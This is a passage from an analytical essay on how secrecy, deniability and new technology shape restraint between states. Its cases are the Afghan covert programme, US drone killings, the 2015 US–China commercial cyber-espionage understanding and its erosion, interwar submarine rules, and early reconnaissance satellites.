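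Secrecy can also leave room for a covert operation to expand. In March 1985 President Reagan authorised more sophisticated weapons for the Afghan insurgents, and the aim of the covert American programme changed from harassing Soviet troops to forcing them out. His administration still concealed some of its actions to keep the war from escalating, as War on the Rocks (2019) recounts. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war despite the programme's much greater ambition.

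### Targeted killing and the ban on assassination

American policy on assassination suggests that partial secrecy can also do lasting damage to a rule. In 1976 President Ford banned political assassination by executive order, and his successors kept a ban in force. As late as July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's killings of Palestinian militants. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States began killing suspected terrorists outside its declared battlefields, mostly with drones. It did so in Yemen in 2002 and in Pakistan from 2004.

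Andris Banka and Adam Quinn argue in *Killing Norms Softly* (2018) that partial secrecy made this change easier. For years officials would not formally confirm the drone campaign in Pakistan, but leaks and hints kept it in the news. Journalists and the public got used to it before the government had to justify it. President Obama openly discussed the strikes only in 2012, almost eight years after they began. Washington never announced that it was giving up the old rule, so critics never had a clear moment at which to oppose the change.

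The ban remained in force, but government lawyers held that killing enemy fighters in an armed conflict was not assassination. This narrowed what the ban covered without changing its wording. The United States could keep the ban and continue the killings because it never openly broke the rule, as Schelling's point about open breaches would suggest.

Secrecy was probably only part of the cause. The attacks of 2001 gave the United States a much stronger motive, and armed drones let it kill people in remote places without risking a pilot. Some of the killings were not secret. A senior Pentagon official praised the 2002 strike in Yemen on television within days. Israel had acknowledged its own policy since 2000, and other countries still followed. In 2015 Britain announced that it had killed one of its own citizens with a drone in Syria, and justified the strike as self-defence.

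The people killed were also mostly members of armed groups, which had no comparable restraint to withdraw, so these killings are a weak test of restraint between states. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad and acknowledged it the same night. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. A rival government was able to harm the United States in return, which the earlier targets could rarely do.

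### Denials that nobody believes

In both Korea and Pakistan, the people who mattered most knew who was responsible. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018) that this is common. Covert action was often hard to deny convincingly even during the Cold War, and leaders now deliberately exploit the ambiguity that an unconvincing denial creates. Cormac and Aldrich therefore define covert action as interference that a government does not acknowledge, whether or not others can see who is behind it.

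Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 shows why such a denial can still be worth making. Soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula while Moscow denied they were Russian, and Russia annexed it within about three weeks. A denial that only slows the other side's response may be enough if the act is a kind of breakout, because the result is hard to reverse by the time everyone drops the pretence.

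Open secrets may be growing more common. Winter-Levy points to commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as Bellingcat, which published the identities of Russian agents suspected of poisoning a former spy in England. Such exposure weakens the first of Carson's two mechanisms, because a leader cannot avoid public anger by hiding an attack that people have already read about. It also shows other governments what a state has done and whether anyone punished it.

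### Which limit the silence protects

Carson's account and that of Banka and Quinn are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because they concern different limits. In Korea, silence helped prevent an open war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it did nothing to stop the killing between Soviet and American airmen, which continued until the war ended. In the targeted killings, the denied acts were themselves eroding the rule at risk.

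Deniability is therefore most likely to preserve restraint when both sides fear crossing some larger limit and the state denying its actions still keeps within boundaries its rival can observe. Soviet aircraft stayed in the north, which gave the Americans some evidence that Moscow did not want a bigger war. It also helps if the conflict that led to the breach ends, as the Korean War did in 1953, because a single tolerated incident then need not become the usual practice.

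The victim's silence does more harm when the act recurs. In the formula for p, each breach carries a fresh risk of retaliation. If the victim has already ignored several breaches, the attacker will reasonably put that risk close to zero, and even a modest temptation is then enough to break restraint. Other states watching can conclude that they face little risk either, and as more of them act, the next culprit becomes harder to identify.

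A victim can sometimes avoid this by responding covertly. In his reply to reviewers in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Carson cites the previous year's clashes between Iran and the United States, in which a covert response could look like a wish to calm things down and an open one like an invitation to a wider fight. A covert penalty can deter the attacker without causing a public quarrel between the two governments. But third states may never learn of it, so it does little to deter them from similar acts.

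## The 2015 US–China understanding on commercial cyber espionage

From 2013 the United States publicly accused China of hacking American companies, then brought criminal charges and finally threatened sanctions. In September 2015 China promised not to steal business secrets by hacking in order to help companies compete. The number of known break-ins was already falling by then and kept falling into 2016. By 2018 the American government was accusing China of breaking the promise, while some specialists thought China was still keeping it. They could disagree because whether a theft broke the promise depended on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe.

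### How the promise came about

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, publicly traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The same year, an independent commission estimated that intellectual property theft cost the United States more than $300 billion annually, with China responsible for 50 to 80 per cent. Segal and Laskai cite this estimate in *A New Old Threat*, but it covers every kind of intellectual property theft, and they warn that hacking's effect on American competitiveness is hard to measure.

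President Obama prepared to confront Xi Jinping about the hacking at a summit in June 2013, but by then Edward Snowden had begun leaking documents about American spying, which weakened the American position. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. The United States had never charged foreign officials with commercial hacking before. The officers were unlikely to stand trial. In April 2015 Obama added a more practical threat by signing an executive order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profited from such theft.

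Two months later the government disclosed a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records. Hackers had taken data on about 22 million people, and American officials suspected China. Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, recalls that the administration was careful to treat this as ordinary political spying, and that the director of national intelligence even expressed some professional admiration. The breach worsened relations, but the sanctions under discussion were for theft from companies.

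In the weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015, leaks to the press suggested that Washington was about to impose sanctions. According to Segal and Laskai, the targets would have included state-owned companies and senior officials. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate, and Obama and Xi announced the resulting understanding on 25 September.

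### What the promise covered

The United States and China each promised not to carry out or "knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Conventus Law (2015). Trade secrets and other confidential business information counted as intellectual property. The commitment covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

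A government breaks this promise only if it carries out the theft or knowingly supports it, so hacking by criminals acting on their own doesn't count. The theft must also be done by computer, so recruiting an employee to smuggle out documents is not obviously covered. The purpose must be commercial, so a Chinese agency would break the promise by passing a company's stolen pricing data to a Chinese competitor, but not by stealing the same company's fighter jet plans for the air force.

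The presidents described the understanding slightly differently. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama ruled out theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, speaking through an interpreter, ruled out online theft of intellectual property without mentioning its purpose. Xi had also told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion Chinese. Obama accepted this and said he could not vouch for every American either. He said the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and kept the option of sanctions.

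The distinction between commercial and state spying was an American one. The Justice Department held that gathering economic intelligence for the government was routine, but spying to benefit particular companies was not. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) points out that few other countries would have recognised this distinction. Snowden's documents showed that American intelligence had itself broken into the network of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Washington said in its defence that it did not give what it took to American companies. Chinese officials had called the American complaints hypocritical, but China then accepted the distinction in similar agreements with Britain, Canada and Australia, and as a member of the G20.

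Obama said at the press conference that the United States did not hack for commercial gain. If so, it gave up nothing by promising not to, and it could not punish a breach by resuming the practice. The United States was asking China to hold back in exchange for avoiding sanctions and having a successful summit. The arrangement was therefore a weak case of mutual restraint, and it depended heavily on China continuing to believe that compliance would spare it penalties.

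### What FireEye counted

Nearly every early assessment of the deal used evidence from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), according to Chua's *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (2017). FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed activity since February 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It linked intrusions to groups by their tools, targets, working hours and traces such as the language settings in malicious code. It counted only successful remote entries into a victim's network. The data came from Mandiant's investigations and FireEye's monitoring services and products.

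FireEye found 262 such compromises, 182 at American organisations and 80 at organisations elsewhere. It plotted the number active in each month but did not print the values. Chua estimated some from the chart. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* and MIT Technology Review give others.

| Month | Active compromises | Given by |
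|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | FCW |
| December 2014 | 35 | Chua |
| August 2015 | 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 (deal announced) | 10 | Chua, MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | 3, or fewer than 5 | Chua, FCW |

The monthly numbers add up to far more than 262, so the chart evidently counts each intrusion once for every month it lasted. Part of the fall could therefore be due to victims finding and expelling hackers sooner, rather than to fewer hackers getting in.

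Most of the decline came before the deal. It began in earnest in mid-2014, and there was a further drop shortly before Xi's visit. FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. FireEye concluded that the deal was one event among larger changes that had been under way for years.

Chua argues that the deal still made a difference. By his estimates, compromises fell by 57 per cent between December 2014 and August 2015 and by 70 per cent between September 2015 and May 2016, so the decline sped up in percentage terms. But the second figure is based on a fall from 10 compromises to 3. The chart is also compatible with a final count of 4, which would make the fall 60 per cent, close to the earlier rate. Chua also found that the count varied less from month to month after the deal, but a count so close to zero has little room to vary.

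FireEye could see only the activity detected through its clients and products, but other evidence suggests that the decline it recorded was real. In April 2016 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts American electronic spying, testified that Chinese hacking had declined, and the head of the CIA later said much the same. When FireEye announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity.

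Some of the hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. FCW reports that FireEye had been tracking 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, but FireEye saw no data leave those networks. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently in preparation for taking them. Such software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye said it could not tell state espionage from commercial theft in cases like this without knowing who would eventually use the data.

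### Why the intrusions fell

American officials credited their own pressure for the decline. John Carlin, who oversaw the 2014 indictments at the Justice Department, compared the whole campaign to a giant "No trespassing" sign. The timing partly supports him, since the decline began soon after the charges. Publicity alone had done little, as the count was still above 70 in September 2013, seven months after Mandiant exposed Unit 61398.

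Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers, because he had begun a campaign against corruption and some of the hacking was corrupt. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) reprints a passage in which Segal explains that many hackers used the equipment from their day jobs to steal for private profit after hours. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had "hired" Unit 61398 to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the deal because it was trying to modernise the army and reduce corruption. He said the deal hurt the companies and army units that had profited from the hacking, but mattered little to China as a whole.

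At the same time, Xi was bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control and directing them to prepare for war. The main step, the creation of the Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, too late to have caused most of the decline. But Xi had already taken charge of a new internet security body in February 2014.

A less reassuring explanation is that the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which had more skilled hackers. Unnamed American officials told the Washington Post as early as 2015 that the indictments had caused this shift. The army's hackers had been careless. Several groups sometimes broke into the same network without coordinating, and members of Unit 61398 used the unit's connection to log in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts, which China's censorship otherwise blocked. Segal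 and Laskai think Beijing may never have meant to give up commercial theft, only to stop getting caught. On this explanation, the number of detected intrusions fell at first because the new hackers were still building their infrastructure, and later because they were harder to detect.

Chinese state hackers may also have become more selective. Dave Aitel, a former NSA employee whom Segal quotes, said that hackers who can break into any system don't need to break into all of them. Greg Austin, who has written a book on Chinese cyber policy, told MIT Technology Review that state hackers used to take everything they could reach and sort it later. A group looking for the design of a solar panel would pick up the manufacturer's prices too, which made the theft look commercial. More precise spying would have reduced the apparent number of commercial thefts even if the targets had not changed.

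Some Chinese hackers had moved to targets outside the United States. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. One of its researchers, quoted in Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), said a group that had been attacking the American energy sector was now concentrating on Russia and other former Soviet republics. China could still return to American targets whenever it wanted.

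These explanations are compatible, and more than one was probably at work. If hacking had continued at the same rate, better concealment could explain a drop from 70 to 3 only if FireEye's chance of detecting an intrusion had fallen by about 96 per cent, which is hard to believe in two years. But if the number of intrusions and the share that FireEye detected had each fallen by four fifths, the count would also have dropped to about 3, and outsiders would have seen what looked like almost complete compliance.

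### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three Chinese men who worked for Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. The department said the men had acted "for the purpose of commercial advantage and private financial gain". Private researchers had already linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, so the case as charged was an ordinary crime, which the promise did not cover.

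The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) made the first full official accusation in March 2018, after a long investigation of Chinese trade practices. It found that China "continues its policy and practice" of breaking into American companies' networks for commercial information, as quoted in Asia Times. USTR's announcement shows that it judged the purpose of the thefts by relying on experts who had concluded that they fitted China's industrial policy. That is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but the policy favours aerospace and semiconductors, which China's armed forces also want, so some of the thefts may have had a military purpose. A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) then used the intrusions as one of the grounds for tariffs. In November USTR added that the thefts had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

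Some in Washington disagreed. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (April 2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that "obviously or blatantly contravene" the deal. It argued that Chinese hackers had used the loopholes. For example, a government that has promised not to "knowingly" support theft has a reason to know less about what its hackers do.

Lewis was more positive. "Most people think it's holding," he said in July 2018, though he said the trade war might yet end it (Mitchell, 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). On the same day, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the State Department was still "monitoring" China's compliance and might seek further talks. Another part of the American government had declared the promise broken four months earlier.

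In September the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and partners in the United States and Germany judged that China was clearly or probably in breach of its promises to all three countries. Some of the evidence summarised in The Strategist is thin. The German figures, which put the share of companies affected at 53 per cent and yearly losses at €55 billion, cover spying from all sources, not just China. One of the Australian examples was an attack on a university, and the other, apparently on the mining company Rio Tinto, came to light years before Australia had any agreement with China. That October the United States charged ten people, including Chinese intelligence officers, over hacking for aircraft engine technology. Those charges could not prove a breach either, because the alleged conspiracy ended in May 2015, before the US–China understanding.

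In November 2018, when asked whether China was violating the deal, the senior NSA official Rob Joyce answered, "We think they are." But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the deal was made, as the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reports. He conceded that the matter was not black and white, but thought China was by then well outside the limits. China's foreign ministry rejected the charge as groundless.

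The strongest case came on 20 December, when the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin. Their group, known to researchers as APT10, had allegedly broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to enter their clients' networks. American officials said explicitly that this violated the 2015 promise, and Britain, Australia and other allies made their own accusations. Prosecutors said the campaign began in about 2014. If they were right, it continued through the months in which FireEye's count fell almost to zero.

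### From 2018 to 2026

Later cases showed how hard it is to separate Chinese officials from the hackers who work for them. In July 2020 the Justice Department charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi with stealing from hundreds of companies over more than ten years. Prosecutors said the two men sometimes stole for their own profit and sometimes for the Ministry of State Security. In July 2021 the United States and many allies accused the ministry of employing contract hackers who also ran criminal schemes of their own.

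In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a contractor that allegedly sold Chinese security agencies access to hacked email accounts for $10,000 to $75,000 each. The prosecutors said the company did some of its hacking on orders and some on its own initiative, looking for a buyer afterwards. In the second case, the state can benefit from a theft it did not request.

Recent thefts of AI technology fit the wording of the 2015 understanding poorly. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about the company's AI chips and software while setting up a business in China. Ding misused his access as an employee, so no foreign agency had to break into a network. Prosecutors also did not have to show that the Chinese government had commissioned the theft. Taking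 secrets through insiders is a form of substitution, in which a state or company achieves the forbidden end by a means that the restraint does not cover.

American AI companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation doesn't require breaking into anything, because a company can send questions to a service that is open to customers. Lawyers can dispute whether a model's answers are its developer's intellectual property. Even if they are, the 2015 promise would apply only if the Chinese government knowingly supported the copying.

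Neither government has formally renounced the understanding. American officials cited it by name in December 2018 and alluded to it in July 2021, when the deputy attorney general accused China of disregarding its bilateral and multilateral commitments. Since then they have relied mainly on criminal law, sanctions and export controls. China made a similar accusation in December 2024, when its national cyber emergency centre said that American hackers had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations, but the centre published little that outsiders could check.

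### The hacking that the promise never covered

The two Chinese campaigns that have most alarmed Washington in recent years would both be compatible with the promise. In early 2024 American agencies warned that one of the groups responsible, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They concluded that it was pre-positioning, or gaining access that China could use to disrupt these services in a crisis. The promise did not forbid such preparation for sabotage, because it covered only theft and the hackers had little interest in the companies' trade secrets.

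The second group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies, collected call records and intercepted some communications of senior political figures. This is spying on a government through private networks, which was fair under the American definition of 2015. The administration had also treated the theft of 22 million personnel records as fair.

The promise covered hacking that cost American companies money but left out hacking that was more dangerous to the state. The United States had good reason to accept this, since its own agencies spy on foreign telecoms networks and would not have wanted to stop. But the narrow scope did little to build trust, because a company that finds Chinese hackers in its network cannot quickly tell whether they came to steal its designs, intercept its customers' calls or gain the ability to shut the network down.

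### What wore the promise down

The difficulty of detecting intrusions need not have ended the restraint by itself. In the second section's worked example, a state facing a modest temptation holds back even if its rival catches only one breach in nine, and American intelligence probably caught a larger share. The need to prove an intrusion's purpose was a bigger problem, because investigators could find an intrusion, trace it to a Chinese ministry and still be unable to show that it broke the promise.

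Having to prove a commercial purpose makes punishment much less likely. If each of the five stages from effect to punishment described in the previous section succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a breach is punished in about a third of cases. If investigators must also prove a commercial purpose, and can do so in one case out of four, the chance drops to about 8 per cent, which is too low to sustain restraint even when the temptation to breach is modest.

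Proving the purpose of a theft usually depends on finding out who received the stolen data, which rarely happens. When prosecutors alleged in 2014 that Unit 61398 had taken files from the solar company SolarWorld, the implied beneficiary was a Chinese exporter of solar products, but Austin pointed out that about 400 firms fitted that description.

The use of contractors also made it hard to test whether the Chinese government had "knowingly" supported a theft. Even if Xi was sincere, he might not have been able to control them. FireEye doubted that the 72 groups all took orders from the state, and noted that they included contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals as well as soldiers. Some of the hacking after 2015 may have been a breach by the Chinese leadership, and some may have been a failure to police its own side. American officials could not reliably tell the two apart, and after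 several years of both they had little reason to try.

Xi had made the promise in order to avoid sanctions, but in 2018 the United States began a trade war, imposing tariffs over a long list of complaints, of which hacking was only one. Segal and Laskai suggest that Chinese policymakers may have decided they had little left to gain by keeping the promise.

The worked example, with a temptation of 5, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that tariffs reduce China's payoff by 1.5 whether or not it cheats, and that they replace the punishment it would otherwise face for cheating. Restraint is then worth 1.5 instead of 3, and cheating 3.5 instead of 5, while mutual defection is still worth 1. The chance of detection needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.11 to 0.44. If the tariffs reduce China's payoff by 1.8, even certain detection would not sustain restraint.

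The trade war cannot explain the earliest breaches, however, because the first of the new tariffs took effect in 2018 and prosecutors say that APT10's campaign had been running since about 2014. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's own reforms caused a large, real drop in commercial hacking, but some agencies never entirely stopped because they expected to be able to hide or excuse what they did, and the trade war then removed the main reason to rein them in.

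Segal and Laskai proposed punishing the companies that gain from stolen secrets, as well as the hackers. The United States had just tried this in a related case. In October 2018 the Commerce Department cut off exports of American technology to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chip manufacturer accused of recruiting people to steal designs from Micron, an American competitor. The ban badly damaged Fujian Jinhua within months. At the criminal trial in 2024, the judge acquitted the company for lack of evidence.

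## How new technology changes what restraint is worth

The tariffs of 2018 made China's promise worth less to Beijing, although nothing about hacking had changed. New technology can also change what a state gains by keeping or breaking restraint, as well as what its rival sees. The formulas in the second section help separate these effects. In them, R is the payoff from joint restraint, T from acting alone and P from mutual defection, while B is the payoff in each period after a breakout. The chance that restraint ends is p with a breach and q without one, and L is the delay before discovery.

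| What the technology does | Example | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the gain from defecting | A missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in a surprise attack | T rises, and B too if the advantage lasts |
| Lowers the cost or risk of the act | An armed drone can kill someone in a remote area without risking a pilot | T and P both rise |
| Offers a substitute that the restraint does not cover | Computer models and subcritical experiments replace some nuclear tests | T−R shrinks for the state that has the substitute, and R falls for a rival that lacks it |
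| Blurs the line between permitted and forbidden | A net for clearing space debris closely resembles a weapon against satellites, as Vaynman and Volpe point out | p falls and q rises |
| Brings in new players | Commercial drones give armed groups aircraft that only states could once afford | R falls for states that hold back, and p falls if culprits are hard to tell apart |
| Changes what can be seen | A satellite photographs missile silos | p rises, while q and L fall |

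Making an act cheaper damages restraint more than an equal increase in the gain from acting alone. In the worked example, where T (the payoff from acting alone) is 5, the rival has to catch one breach in nine. If a new weapon adds 1 to the gain from acting alone, T rises to 6 and the rival must catch one in six. If the weapon instead makes the act cheaper by 1, a state saves that amount whether or not its rival also acts. T still rises to 6, but P (the payoff when both act) also rises to 2, and the rival must catch one in three.

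Technology can also strengthen restraint by making open competition worse, as hydrogen bombs did by making nuclear war more destructive. In the worked example, no amount of monitoring could sustain restraint when the temptation was 25 and P, the payoff from open competition, was 1. If P drops to 0, catching about four breaches in five is enough.

One invention often has several of these effects. For example, more efficient AI training lets a developer reach the same result with fewer chips, which can make a breach cheaper and harder to notice.

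### Submarines and the crews of merchant ships

Before submarines, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship was supposed to stop it, search it and normally send it to port under a prize crew. The captain could sink it if, for example, he had no men to spare or feared the enemy would recapture it. But he first had to bring the passengers, crew and ship's papers to safety, according to a 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

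A cruiser could stop a merchant ship and take its crew aboard at little risk, since it outgunned most such ships and had room for prisoners. A submarine of 1914 carried about thirty men, had no room for anyone else and could sink after a single collision or a few shells. It had to surface to stop a ship, losing the concealment that protected it. The merchant ship could meanwhile report the submarine's position by radio.

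Some commanders followed the rule anyway. In October 1914 a German submarine stopped the British steamer Glitra off Norway, ordered its crew into the lifeboats, sank the ship and towed the boats towards the coast. But Britain soon armed merchant ships, encouraged their captains to ram submarines and sent out decoy ships that opened fire with hidden guns once a submarine surfaced nearby. These measures made the rule even more dangerous for submarines to follow.

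In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, where its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships. In May one of them torpedoed the liner Lusitania without warning, killing nearly 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. The United States protested, and Germany, fearing that it would enter the war, restricted the campaign later that year and again in May 1916. Germany could not easily hide or deny such attacks, because the world quickly learned of a sunken liner and knew whose submarines were at work.

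In December 1916 the chief of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, argued that unrestricted submarine warfare, a breakout in the terms used here, was worth the risk. He calculated that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to make peace within five months, before American troops could make a difference. Germany resumed unrestricted attacks on 1 February 1917, and the United States declared war in April. German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons that month, but Britain began to group its merchant ships in escorted convoys and did not give in. A state that overestimates B can therefore abandon restraint for a breakout that never comes.

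After the war, governments applied the old rule to submarines. A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 never took effect, but Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced by the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search, a submarine had to put everyone aboard in a place of safety before sinking it. Lifeboats counted only if they were safe in the weather at the time because land or another ship was nearby. The United States, France, Britain, Italy and Japan reaffirmed the rule on 6 November 1936, as *Submarine and Place of Safety* recounts. Germany joined them that month, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties. The rule was binding law, but in wartime its only real enforcement was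 whatever the injured side or an angry neutral could do in response.

The drafters had not removed the danger to submarines that obeyed the rule. Papers Past's *Treaty of London*, a newspaper item from 1935, reports a problem raised by the *Manchester Guardian*. A submarine far from land needed another ship to pick up its target's crew and had to leave that ship alone, but the rescuing ship might have a duty to attack the submarine. Aircraft had also become a much greater threat to surfaced submarines since 1918. The rule restricted Germany more than Britain. Britain depended on imports and had a large surface fleet, so it gained protection and gave up little. Germany had few surface ships and gave up its best means of cutting off those imports.

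When war began in 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rule, but within weeks it had largely stopped applying it to British ships. Britain had meanwhile given its merchant ships a military role. Its 1938 handbook already instructed captains to report submarines, as Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* notes, and on 1 October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had ordered merchant ships to ram them if possible. The Nuremberg tribunal, whose judgment the French history website PHDN reproduces, later held that the reporting orders had made these ships part of the navy's warning network. It therefore declined to convict Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, over attacks on armed British merchant ships.

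The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the rule by letting submarines sink neutral ships in declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. One of his orders, quoted in CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, told commanders to "have a care only for your own ship". The judges answered that a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship go. But they did not base his sentence on these breaches, according to another extract from the judgment on PHDN. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's testimony that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

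### Why similar weapons led to different choices

If submarines made it too disadvantageous to obey the rule against attacking merchant ships, every navy that had them should have broken it about as readily. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares British and German conduct in three kinds of warfare that governments had condemned before the war: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of civilians and poison gas. At first both countries wanted to avoid all three, though they thought each had military value. Submarine attacks escalated within weeks and city bombing within about a year, but neither country used gas against the other. All three cases come from one war between the same two countries, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain the outcomes.

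Legro tested four explanations of why some accidents led to escalation and others did not. The first was Clausewitz's idea of friction, the confusion of battle, which should affect both sides alike. The second was the security dilemma, in which fear of the other side leads a state to act first. It predicts little escalation in these cases, because neither side risked much by waiting. The third was traditional organisation theory, which predicts that armed services will use whatever weapons they have routines for. The fourth, Legro's own, was organisational culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He expected a service to treat an accident as grounds for escalation if the forbidden weapon suited those beliefs, and to play it down otherwise.

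On the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the liner Athenia, killing 112 people, despite Hitler's orders to spare such ships. Its commander said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Legro doubts this, because the evening was clear and the submarine came very close. German crews had trained to attack merchant shipping and had to be instructed in the submarine rules on the eve of war. In December the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen within easy range, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. The Royal Navy believed in battleships and regarded submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. But obeying the rules also put Salmon at a disadvantage, because a German aircraft then appeared and drove it off.

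The roles were reversed in the air. When British bombers hit Mönchengladbach in May 1940, Germany did not retaliate in kind, and its air force kept to its main role of supporting the army. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets and struck London, killing four people. Churchill had reason to suspect an accident but called for a raid on Berlin the next day. Legro attributes the difference largely to the Royal Air Force's belief in bombing an enemy's homeland.

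Gas suited neither country's preferred way of fighting. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from an American ship. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side began using gas in response.

Legro concluded that culture predicted this pattern better than the three alternatives. His book *Cooperation under Fire* (2013, first published in 1995) extends the comparison to deliberate decisions. *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (2014, first published in 1996) treats wartime decisions on the use of force as especially hard tests for a cultural theory, and one would expect governments fighting for survival to put strategy before habit.

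His findings rule out a purely technological explanation. Britain and Germany had comparable submarines and bombers, but each was quicker to escalate with the weapon its own armed services believed in. In practice, T is a government's estimate, often based on advice from the service that would do the fighting, although it appears in the formulas as a fact about the weapon.

Separating culture from strategic interest is harder. British surface ships had driven much of Germany's merchant fleet from the sea, so British submarines gave up few targets by keeping the rule. Legro replies that until the late 1930s the Royal Navy had mainly expected to fight Japan, an island country highly vulnerable to submarine blockade, and had not seriously planned one. This is good evidence that culture shaped its plans. But the American navy, which Legro says had also neglected the submarine between the wars,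 attacked Japanese merchant ships without restriction from the start. According to Theatrum Belli, the navy's lawyers knew that this would violate the 1936 rule and had prepared justifications. Fear of retaliation in kind also explains the non-use of gas at least as well as culture does. Culture probably influenced who broke a rule first more than it influenced whether the rule survived a long war.

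### Satellites that both sides let pass

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Moscow dismissed this as "legalized espionage", according to a text in the CIA's online reading room. The United States instead flew U-2 aircraft over Soviet territory in secret, until the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960.

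That August, the American Corona satellite programme returned its first successful film. The film took days to reach analysts and showed large objects without much detail, according to Isegoria's *They would verify the treaty without on-site inspections, using their own assets*. But analysts could still use it to count missile sites. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and in September, largely because of Corona, it cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Fear of a Soviet lead in missiles had helped drive American missile building, but that lead did not exist.

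The Soviet Union was slow to accept being photographed from space. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American officials feared that admitting to the satellites would push Moscow from protest to interference. War on the Rocks says that both countries had photographic satellites by 1962 and that neither significantly protested about the other's. But *Surveillance from Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, was still reporting bitter Soviet complaints in October 1963. Soviet diplomats had also been asking the United Nations to outlaw spying from space, and they dropped the demand only that autumn. The Soviet Union's own satellites were probably a major reason, since a ban would now have stopped it from photographing the United States.

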